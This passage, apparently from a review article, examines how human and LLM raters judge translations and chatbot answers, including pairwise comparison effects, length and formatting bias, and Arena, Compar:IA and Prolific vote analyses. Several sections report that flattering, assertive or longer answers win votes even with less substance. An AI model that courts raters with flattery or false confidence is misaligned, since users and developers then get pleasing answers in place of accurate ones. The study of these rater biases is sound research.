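In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Nobody can notice an inconsistent name from one sentence, so a translator judging single sentences will treat the two versions as tied on consistency, even if they value it highly. When they see the whole article, the difference becomes visible and their verdict can change, even though the translations and their priorities are the same.

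The study is an imperfect example of equal fluency. Translators who judged the English alone preferred the human version even in single sentences, so the machine was not yet as fluent as a person. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the translators who judged meaning, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have favoured the machine because it stayed closer to the original wording. Agreement between translators was also low, at 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

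### What professional translators noticed

Seeing the whole document doesn't help people who can't recognise the errors in it. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate translations by leading systems from a 2020 competition, mixed with human translations. Both groups used the same 0-to-6 scale and could scroll through the full document. Because they gave ratings rather than pairwise choices, the study is evidence about which differences people notice, not about how they compare outputs.

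For Chinese-to-English translation, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten. The crowd ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh. The crowd's average scores for all ten were close, ranging from 4.83 to 5.11. The crowd's ranking was probably partly noise, because each passage got three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

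The rankings of a third human translation from English to German suggest that the crowd also had a bias. Linguists wrote this translation by rephrasing existing ones as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine. The crowd ranked it fifth, and the competition's own evaluators, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

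Freitag and colleagues then had a different group of professionals mark every error. They counted 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and averaged the points over all passages. In Chinese-to-English translation, machines and humans were nearly level on fluency errors, averaging 0.59 and 0.54 points per passage. The gap was larger for accuracy errors, which averaged 3.75 points for the machines and 2.44 for the humans. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all errors.

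When equally fluent answers still differ in accuracy and raters can see the difference, they judge by accuracy, which is what a developer would want. Equal fluency therefore doesn't have to push judgments towards superficial qualities. The crowd workers evidently saw less of the difference in accuracy, so they had to judge by something else.

Freitag and colleagues built a tie-breaker into their scoring. They set the penalty for minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, at 0.1 points so that these errors would matter mainly between otherwise equal systems. A rater's mild dislike of bullet points works the same way, except that nobody chose it as a tie-breaker or wrote it down.

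### Running out of errors

By the mid-2020s, even trained annotators found little to correct in the output of the best translation systems. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) examined the human scores from the 2024 round of WMT, the field's annual competition. The best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, and the top systems for English to Spanish made hardly any errors.

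The organisers responded much as Meta had. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report choosing more complex source texts, presenting them as whole documents, and using professional annotators.

The same thing can happen to an automatic judge. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the 2024 test is nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. Errors are so rare that differences in the scores from xCOMET, a program that grades translations, come more from its bias toward particular words than from actual mistakes. This is a purer example of a mix change than any study of people can offer, because the program is fixed and its scoring can't change. The same bias was presumably present when translations were bad, but the large errors then had a greater effect on the scores.

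The evidence that errors have become rare comes from human annotators who marked one unchanged system's output on the 2024 and 2026 tests. *North Small Translate* advises some caution because the annotations were done in different months, by a slightly different group of people, and alongside different systems.

WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" human evaluation for its 2026 round and called it one of the year's largest changes. The name suggests that annotators would compare translations directly, as they did at WMT from 2008 to 2016, before the organisers switched to ratings. When most scores fall between 90 and 100, a direct comparison can pick up differences that ratings miss. Seeing two answers side by side may also change which of those differences people care about.

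## Whether comparing two answers changes what counts

In the worked example with fluency and length, the rater kept the same attribute weights and only the pairs changed. Some economists and psychologists doubt that people carry one set of weights from choice to choice. They think the weights depend partly on the options being compared, so an attribute can count for more in one pair than in another even if the rater's underlying values don't change. If they are right, an improving policy could shift the weights just by producing different pairs.

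### Three theories of how options set the weights

A shopper in a wine store chooses between a French bottle at $20 and an Australian one at $10, and buys the Australian. At a restaurant the same two wines cost $60 and $50, and the shopper orders the French one. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, use this story to introduce salience, which is how strongly an attribute stands out from the average of the options in view. One formula they use for it is:

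salience of an attribute = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Here a is the option's own level of the attribute and ā is the average level across the options. Because of the denominator, the same gap stands out less when all the levels are high. The buyer then gives extra weight to whichever attribute is more salient. If that is quality, the buyer's valuation is:

value = [2 / (1 + δ)] × quality − [2δ / (1 + δ)] × price

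If price is more salient, the two weights swap places. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower δ means a stronger distortion.

Suppose the French wine's quality is worth $30 to the shopper and the Australian's is worth $20. With fixed weights, the shopper would be indifferent in both places, because the French bottle is always worth $10 more and costs $10 more. In the store, the salience of the French wine's price is 5/35, or 0.14, and that of its quality is 5/55, or 0.09, so the shopper gives price extra weight and chooses the Australian wine. In the restaurant, the salience of the price falls to 5/115, or 0.04. The shopper then gives quality the extra weight and chooses the French wine.

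An equal improvement in two answers would work like the restaurant's markup. If the answers score 3 and 2 for accuracy, the better one's accuracy has a salience of 0.09. If both gain six points, to 9 and 8, that salience drops to 0.03, although the lead is still one point. A rater who behaved like the wine buyer might then give more weight to length. This would be a real change in weights, caused by an equal improvement that one might expect to cancel out. But the calculation needs a true zero, which prices have and accuracy scores usually don't.

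Bordalo and colleagues also let the reference depend on the prices a buyer expected to find, rather than only on the average of the options. Their later review, *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021), lists surprise relative to remembered experience among the things that attract attention. A rater's expectations can change over months of labelling, so under this version of the theory, the rater could judge even the same saved pair differently later.

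The other two theories ignore the levels and use only the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest value of an attribute among the options. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), assume that people focus on the attributes in which their options differ most. In their model a person picks the option with the highest total of:

g(Δ1)·u1 + g(Δ2)·u2 + …

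Each u is the value the person gets from one attribute, each Δ is the range of that value across the options, and the function g increases with that range. On this theory, someone choosing between California and the Midwest will give too much weight to the climate and too little to the many parts of life that hardly differ.

In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021) use the same kind of sum but make the weight fall as the range grows, so a fixed difference looks smaller when the range is wider. For example, paying the same extra amount for a convenient flight feels more expensive when fares run from $400 to $450 than when they run from $200 to $800. They also assume that the weight multiplied by the range still rises with the range, so a big advantage always contributes more than a small one, but less than in proportion to its size.

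### One pair, opposite verdicts

When there are only two answers, the range of an attribute is the gap between them on that attribute. Suppose answer A is better by 0.2 on each of three points of substance, and answer B is better by 0.5 on length. Let each attribute's weight equal the gap under focusing and 1 / (0.1 + gap) under relative thinking.

| Theory | Weight on each point of substance | Weight on length | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
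|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Focusing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | B |
| Relative thinking | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.00 | 0.83 | A |

Scores can be compared only within each row, because the three sets of weights use different scales. A rater with fixed weights narrowly prefers A. Focusing reverses the choice because B's advantage is concentrated in one attribute, while A's is spread over three. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration. Relative thinking instead strengthens the preference for A.

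Whether the two theories disagree depends on how many attributes the rater perceives. If the three points of substance merge into a single impression that A is better by 0.6, both theories predict that the rater will choose A, by 0.36 to 0.25 under focusing and 0.86 to 0.83 under relative thinking. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that their theory can't determine what the attributes are and that the framing of a choice may influence them. Raters might therefore choose differently on a form that asks separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity than on one that asks only which answer is better.

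The theories also differ on what happens as a policy improves. When the fluency gap in a pair shrinks from 1 to 0.2, fluency's contribution falls to a fifth of its original size under fixed weights. Under focusing, it falls to a twenty-fifth, because the weight shrinks along with the gap. Under relative thinking, it falls by only about a quarter, from 0.91 to 0.67, because the rater becomes more sensitive to the small differences that remain. Focusing would therefore make a mix change much worse, while relative thinking would offset most of it.

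As the policy improves, a rater's verdict on a saved pair can change if the range includes answers the rater remembers, but not if the two answers on screen alone set the range. Kőszegi and Szeidl allow the set that determines focus to differ from the options on offer, as do Bushong and colleagues, although both papers mostly assume that the two sets are identical.

### What shoppers and volunteers did

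Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested focusing against relative thinking in a laboratory. Participants chose between high- and low-quality versions of several products while Somerville varied the prices. The results favoured relative thinking. When a price increase widened the range of prices, people bought more, as if each dollar mattered less. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more when the choice included an extra option that should have been irrelevant.

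In one experiment, Bushong and colleagues asked some people to imagine going to buy a phone, expecting to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the store. Others imagined expecting to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes. The researchers then told everyone that the phone cost $500 and that they had spent 30 minutes in the store, and asked whether they would fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5. People who had expected the narrow range of prices and the wide range of times were more willing, which fits relative thinking, since $5 looks large next to a $20 range. In a version with real work, people ranked four combinations of tasks and pay, and again a wider range made them less sensitive to differences within it.

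Focusing also has experimental support. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Carlson and Wengström (2021) added options that people did not choose but that widened the largest difference in an attribute. Participants then made inconsistent choices more often, which the researchers took as evidence of focusing. In *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2019) studied choices with benefits on a few dates and costs spread over many. They reported a bias toward the concentrated benefits, as focusing predicts.

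These results may be compatible. Bushong and colleagues suggest that focusing affects how much attention people pay to an attribute, while relative thinking affects how they perceive differences within it. They expect relative thinking to dominate in many choices with two attributes. Later laboratory work with paid tasks broadly supports this division. Wider ranges reduced an attribute's weight in simple choices but increased it as the number of attributes grew, and time pressure also shifted choices towards focusing. A rater hurrying through two long answers seems closer to the complex case, but none of these experiments involved judging text.

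A theory based on range alone is probably too simple. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) found that placing an extra inferior option inside the existing range changed people's choices, even though it shouldn't affect any weights that depend on range.

This research is also hard to apply to pairwise labels because they compare only two answers. Somerville gave people three options, so changing a price could change the range without changing the difference between two of the options. With only two answers, the range is the difference between them, so neither can change without the other. A rater whose weights depend on that difference therefore makes the same choices as a rater with stable tastes for whom the second hundred words of extra length matter more, or less, than the first hundred. An experimenter can still measure whether doubling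 the difference more than doubles its effect, as focusing predicts, or less than doubles it, as relative thinking predicts.

### Differences that only a comparison reveals

In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee studied whether an attribute counts at all when people see only one option. In his best-known example, one music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. When people saw only one of the two, those who saw the new-looking one offered more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

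Hsee called this explanation the evaluability hypothesis. An attribute is easy to evaluate if a person can tell whether a given level is good or bad without seeing an alternative. Attributes that are hard to evaluate have little influence when people judge a single option and more influence when they see two options together.

A list of twelve sources in an AI answer may mean little by itself but look thorough beside a list of five. Comparison can also make accuracy easier to judge. A reader who knows the subject can recognise a false statement in a single answer, but someone who doesn't may notice it only because the other answer contradicts it. The hypothesis implies that which attributes count in a comparison depends on which ones the rater could already judge without it, not that comparisons always favour superficial attributes.

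Hsee and Jiao Zhang extended the argument in 2004 with what they called distinction bias. People who compare options side by side tend to overestimate how much a difference in degree will matter once they have only one of them. In a shop, one television may look noticeably sharper than the one beside it, though neither would look blurry at home. Kőszegi and Szeidl cite a similar finding about student housing. New students expected their happiness to depend on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and gave little thought to features that varied less, such as social life. The happiness of students who had lived there didn't follow the same pattern.

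Raters see two answers, while an ordinary chatbot user usually sees one. A label can therefore accurately record a preference that the rater would never have noticed as a user. This mismatch exists from the first labelling round, so it isn't drift in itself. But it could matter more in later rounds if the obvious faults disappear first and the remaining differences are ones that people notice only side by side.

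The extra sensitivity can also be an advantage, because a difference can matter even if readers wouldn't notice it when seeing only one of the answers. For example, one answer may handle a rare exception slightly better, which may benefit someone who relies on it.

### LLM judges scoring answers alone and in pairs

Researchers can show an LLM judge answers singly or in pairs, thousands of times, without earlier judgments affecting later ones. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used this independence in *The Comparative Trap* to compare pointwise and pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the LLM scored each answer separately and the higher score won. In pairwise judging, it read both answers and picked the better one.

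The experiment used two sets of answer pairs with known human preferences. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from several chatbots. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human choice.

| Judge | Adversarial, scored alone | Adversarial, in a pair | Ordinary, scored alone | Ordinary, in a pair |
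|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Every judge did worse on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones when it compared two answers than when it scored them separately. Jeong and colleagues argue that seeing two answers together draws attention to superficial differences, which is harmful only when those differences mislead. Comparison may do better on ordinary pairs partly because two answers scored separately can easily get the same score, which leaves the judge with no preference.

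The harm on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 points for GPT-4o. All four judges are now old, and the trend across them gives some reason to expect less harm with newer ones, at least on these pairs.

Jeong and colleagues had judges explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it preferred. This suggests that the judges more often gave flaws too little weight than missed them, although a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

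In another test, the judge analysed each answer in isolation before comparing them. GPT-4o mini's agreement on adversarial pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%. When it wrote the same kind of separate analyses with both answers in view, agreement rose only to 68.7%, so keeping the other answer out of sight during the analysis was what helped that judge. On ordinary pairs, however, the isolated analyses lowered its agreement from 67.2% to 64.1%.

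In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of particular superficial features more directly. They used four open models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen. For each pair of MT-Bench answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The rewriting model was told not to change any facts, even to correct mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

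Judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but their preference switched only about 9% of the time when they scored the answers separately. The three styles of rewriting had nearly the same effect, and the pairwise rate was between 32% and 38% for every judge, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model or one style.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the exact number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. Both answers in each pair followed all three, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the comparison prompt explicitly offered that option.

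The many identical scores make the contrast between 35% and 9% harder to interpret. If a judge's scores are coarse, a rewrite can make an answer slightly more attractive without changing its score. Separate scoring would then look resistant to style partly because it misses small differences of every kind. That would also fit its poorer results on ordinary pairs in *The Comparative Trap*.

Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this by adding real differences in quality. They paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the worse answer more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. Separate scoring could therefore detect the differences in quality, and assertiveness influenced it less than it influenced pairwise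 judgments.

A constant bonus for assertiveness will overturn a small lead more often than a large one. The larger drop for smaller rule violations therefore doesn't require the judge's weights to change, though it resembles what might happen as a policy improves. The evidence that weights depend on the procedure comes from judging the same answers both in pairs and separately. It shows that pairwise comparison can give style more weight than separate scoring does, but not that this weight grows as answers get better.

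If the weights also vary from pair to pair, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in 8% of samples for one Llama 3 judge and 11% for another. Random errors can also produce it, so the inconsistency is only weak evidence that the weights change.

### Lawyers comparing legal work

People may not share these weaknesses. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or analysing a court's order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and analytical depth. For some tasks, the lawyers compared outputs in pairs. For others, they scored each output against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

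Comparisons matched the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did. The lawyers picked the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score. About three-quarters of the judgments on individual rubric criteria gave outputs of different quality the same number of points.

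In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-quality output was also the longer one, so a lawyer who cared only about length would have scored almost perfectly. The comparisons might have beaten the rubrics just by giving more weight to length, rather than by helping experts see quality they would otherwise miss.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new version of the lower-quality one, meant to be longer than the excellent output by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,500 words and the lower-quality one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. Each lawyer then judged pairs they had seen before, with the longer version replacing the shorter one.

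| Pair | Judgments | Excellent output wins, original lengths | Excellent output wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent output went from being a clear favourite to losing slightly more often than it won. The overall fall was 26.7 points, with a wide 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1 because only 12 people took part.

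Yang and colleagues estimate length's share of the original advantage with a simple model. Let L be the part associated with length and Q the part that comes from everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is the remaining 7.0 points of the excellent outputs' original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of that advantage, with an interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

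The lawyers may have had good reasons for some of their reversals, so not all of this should be called length bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and be more useful, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting an output to a new length can change its quality in other ways. The longer versions were written under instructions to meet a lower standard, but nobody independently established how much worse they were.

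The original comparisons also provide a rough check on how the size of a gap in word count affects its influence. Yang and colleagues sorted them into four groups by the size of that gap. The higher-quality output won 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% of the time, in order from the smallest gaps to the largest. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was. That fits relative thinking, in which a gap's influence levels off as the gap grows, better than focusing, in which the influence increases ever faster. However, Yang and colleagues didn't assign the gaps at random, and pairs with different gaps came from different tasks and quality levels.

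It is still unknown whether the lawyers gave length more weight when comparing two answers than they would have when judging one alone. In the follow-up, lawyers compared the reversed pairs but did not score them, so there is no matching measurement of how much length affects a judgment of one output. A rubric is also a poor substitute for an overall impression of a single answer, because it directs attention to a fixed list of criteria. Each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three versions of a task in succession, and could easily have compared them informally.

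Another limitation is that the quality instructions called for an excellent output to be better in all six respects at once, so the lawyers rarely had to trade precision against depth or clarity against completeness. The predictions of focusing and relative thinking differ most in those trade-offs. Yang and colleagues tested outputs with mixed strengths, but only on LLM judges. All the tasks came from the kind of litigation and transactional work that large American firms do, and raters with less expertise than these lawyers may weigh answers differently.

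### From one comparison to a changing policy

The human evidence supports the fairly general claim that the available options can change how people weigh attributes. Experiments with products, prices and paid work show this directly, though their results differ on whether a wider range raises or lowers an attribute's weight. The lawyers' judgments show that length can be associated with a large part of experts' preferences between AI outputs. The finding that style has more influence when answers are compared directly than when they are scored separately comes from LLM judges.

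Results from LLM judges can't replace results from human judges here. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues compared how the lawyers and GPT-5.4 ranked the three quality levels on each task. When both used pairwise comparisons, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.375 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The correlation with the lawyers was higher for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, at 0.611. These correlations are crude because each task has only three levels, but they give no reason to assume that an LLM judge's 35% flip rate would apply to people.

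None of these experiments followed the same raters while a policy improved, so none shows attribute weights changing with quality. The closest comparison in *JudgmentBench* comes from the length-reversal experiment, where length was associated with 15.8 points of the excellent output's advantage over an intermediate one and 9.6 points of its advantage over a good one. A rater who gave length the same weight in both cases could have produced this difference, because in the original data the excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones but only 1.4 times as long as the good ones. The smaller figure therefore may not mean that length mattered less when the other output was better. Votes on Chatbot Arena cover a much wider range of quality, so they can be used to estimate the weight on formatting separately for weaker and stronger models.

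## Length, formatting and confidence in human votes

Researchers usually estimate how much presentation affects votes by adding measures of it to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control. The method comes from work on LLM judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a regression that predicted an LLM judge's choices partly from the difference in length between two answers. Setting that difference to zero estimated what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long, and raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena at the time, later applied the same idea to the site's human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024).

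### How to read a style coefficient

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each feature of the answers:

log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + …

Each β is a model's score, each z is answer A's lead in one feature, and each γ is the coefficient on that feature. LMSYS measured a lead as a proportion:

lead = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

A 40-token answer has a large lead in length over a 20-token answer (0.33), while a 520-token answer has almost no lead over a 500-token answer (0.02). These leads were then rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation.

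LMSYS's coefficient on length was 0.249, so one standard deviation of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, an answer that much longer wins 56% of the time instead of 50%.

The model scores account for differences in average quality between models, but not for differences in quality among answers from the same model. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient includes some of that extra quality.

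The coefficient can also change while a voter's priorities stay the same, because its size depends on how much variation the regression leaves unexplained. In the earlier fluency and length example, the rater's weight on length was 0.3 throughout. A regression that included length but not fluency would give length a coefficient of about 0.27 in the first round and 0.56 in the later one (using a bell curve in place of the logistic one). The coefficient roughly doubles because the unmeasured gaps in fluency have shrunk, so the same lead in length decides more votes. A style coefficient can therefore rise because of a mix change alone, or stay steady because a weight change offsets the mix change.

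### Arena's coefficients in 2024 and 2025

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis with the number of emojis and tone as added features. An LLM classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table compares the coefficients on the four features that both analyses include.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
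| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting in both years. The coefficients barely changed between them, and neither post gives margins of error, so the small differences may be noise. Adding tone and emojis to the regression could also have shifted the other coefficients slightly. For example, when LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

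These figures and the stable style coefficients that LMArena reported in July 2025 provide no evidence that voters cared more about style in 2025 than in 2024.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared Arena answers from the summer of 2024 with answers from April to July 2025. The average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens, the average number of bold passages from 6 to 18, and the share of answers with an emoji from 2% to 15%.

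LMSYS's measure divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, which had grown by about three-quarters. If voters had valued each extra token as much in 2025 as in 2024, the coefficient on length should have risen by roughly three-quarters too, because a given percentage lead would have contained that many more tokens. Instead, it held steady. Voters seem to have responded to proportions, so being 20% longer helped an answer about as much as before, while an extra hundred tokens helped it less. Whether the weight on length changed therefore depends on whether it is measured per token or per percent. The comparison is rough, because the April 2025 analysis came out near the start of Caoui's second period.

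### Where extra length and bold stop helping

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, where people compare two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from it. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they first rebuilt what each voter had seen. Their joint model covers the 127,092 votes with complete measurements and includes a score for each of 116 models, as well as formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

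In that model, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, with a 95% interval of 8.8% to 13.6%. The same increase in length raised them by 8.3% (5.7% to 10.6%). Between evenly matched AI models, a 50% chance of winning would rise to about 53% with the extra bold text and 52% with the extra length. Varied vocabulary had a larger coefficient than either, at 16.8%.

The effects of these features are hard to separate because the features often occur together. On the same votes, the estimate for bold was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language to the model. The figure for length probably understates the combined effect of everything that goes with a longer answer. The joint model also includes the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio falls automatically as an answer gets longer,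 and it had a large negative coefficient, so that coefficient includes some of the advantage of long answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues then split the votes by answer length. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones.

Unlike LMSYS, they measured a lead in length as the difference in tokens. Suppose answer A is 200 tokens longer than answer B. If B has 300 tokens, A's proportional lead (the difference divided by the combined length) is 0.25, but if B has 1,300 tokens, it is only 0.07. Voters who respond to proportions would therefore produce much the same pattern, which agrees with the Arena coefficients. A short answer is also more likely to be a refusal or to leave out something the voter needed, so extra words may add more to a short answer. Under either explanation, another hundred tokens should help a policy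 less as its answers grow, which makes an ever-stronger preference for length less likely.

The researchers also sorted the models into three tiers by their ratings and estimated the formatting coefficients within each.

| Change in odds per standard deviation | Bold | Lists | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | +20.3% | +13.8% | +10.5% |
| Middle tier | +12.2% | +8.8% | +1.0% |
| Top tier | +13.5% | −5.4% | +13.7% |

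Bold text mattered less among the top models than among the bottom ones, and lists went from helping at the bottom to slightly hurting at the top. Headers were the exception, with a slightly higher coefficient at the top. Closer competition tends to raise style coefficients even when voters' priorities stay the same, so the lower coefficient for bold is some evidence against the idea that people simply rely more on formatting once answers are good.

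This isn't strong evidence, though. The tiers come from the same votes as the coefficients, and Zilinskas and colleagues don't report intervals for the tiers. Top models may already use so much bold that a little more makes no difference. Comparing weak models with strong ones is also only an indirect way to see how voters' preferences change as models improve. The researchers' published tables include the date of each vote, so someone could estimate the coefficients separately for each period. So far, the researchers have only checked that their main results hold when they resample the data by week.

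The effect of formatting on votes may depend more on how much a voter has seen than on how good the models are. Most people voted after a single exchange, and bold raised the odds of winning those votes by 15.8%. When voters had exchanged at least two messages with the models, it raised the odds by only 3.1%. The estimates for length (10.9% and 7.7%) did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that bold helps people find their way around an unfamiliar answer and matters less once they have other evidence about the models. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits.

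### Substance and flattery

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for researchers and AI developers, runs a study in which people talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose and pick a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast up to June 2026 by people from the general population of the UK and the US. LLMs scored the conversations for properties such as whether the model achieved what the person wanted and how much it flattered them.

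Prolific estimated how each property affected the odds of winning in 49,383 of these votes. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each property multiplies those odds, first on its own and then with a strength score for each model included.

| Property | On its own | With model strength included |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the person's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
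| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the analysis accounts for model strength, substance affects votes about twice as much as flattery does, and wordier answers do slightly worse. Prolific concludes that the public has better taste than AI researchers tend to assume.

Prolific sells access to human raters, so it benefits from evidence that their judgment is good. Outsiders can't check the LLMs' scores because Prolific doesn't release the conversations. If the scoring LLMs could see the person's replies as well as the model's answers, their scores for substance may partly reflect how pleased the person seemed, which would inflate the apparent effect of substance on votes.

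One of Prolific's explanations also doesn't fit its figures. Prolific attributes most of the drop in the sycophancy ratio, from 1.33 before the adjustment to 1.12 after it, to weak models that happen to flatter people. But if weak models flattered more, the adjustment would have raised the ratio. The drop implies that models that flattered more also tended to win more.

Prolific's results over time bear more directly on drift. Prolific tracked how often the winning answer was less effective than the other but wordier or more flattering. The share of contests decided this way rose from 6.6% towards 9%. Between mid-2025 and 2026, the lead of wins based on substance over these wins also shrank, from about 10 percentage points to about 6.

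Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which creates more near-ties that people decide on surface qualities. These figures are the most direct sign of such a mix change in human votes on recent models. Prolific also found almost no correlation between how new a model was and how much it flattered people, so increasing flattery is unlikely to explain the trend.

However, people giving more weight to flattery could also explain the rise in the share of wins that come from flattery rather than substance. Estimating the sycophancy ratio separately for each period, among pairs with the same gap in substance, would help distinguish the two explanations. Prolific lists tracking the reward for flattery over time among its next projects.

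Style also explains only a small part of what decides a vote. Prolific's best predictor used everything Prolific could measure about a conversation and picked the winner 66% of the time. In close contests, the two answers were similar on every measure. Prolific asked an LLM to explain people's choices, turned the explanations into new features, and scored the conversations again without showing the scorer who had won. The new features made the predictions slightly worse. On Compar:IA, adding length and language to a model that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%.

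### Confident wording

An answer that admits uncertainty can lose to one that doesn't, even when the uncertainty is justified. In Prolific's data, the answer whose confidence better matched the evidence was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Between two evenly matched models, that would reduce that answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%.

Caoui found a similar preference on Chatbot Arena. An LLM classified answers as assertive ("This is the best approach"), tentative ("This might help") or neutral. Caoui then fitted a model of voters' choices that allowed tastes to vary with the person and the prompt. On average, voters strongly disliked tentative answers. They also disliked a negative tone and preferred a positive tone to a neutral one.

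The tentative category includes answers such as "I don't know", so part of this result may reflect voters' wish for any answer at all. Prolific's measure comes closer to isolating a penalty for justified caution, because it is based on whether the hedging was appropriate. But an LLM made that judgment, and it may have been wrong about some of the facts. Caoui's paper is also a preliminary draft.

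Neither analysis shows that the preference for confidence has grown. Caoui's main model assumes tastes were the same in 2024 and 2025. The answers became more confident over that year, with the assertive share rising from 42% to 48% and the tentative share falling from 16% to 14%. Even a constant preference for confidence could decide more contests as models become equally accurate, for the same reason length did in the worked example.

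### Why the estimates for length disagree

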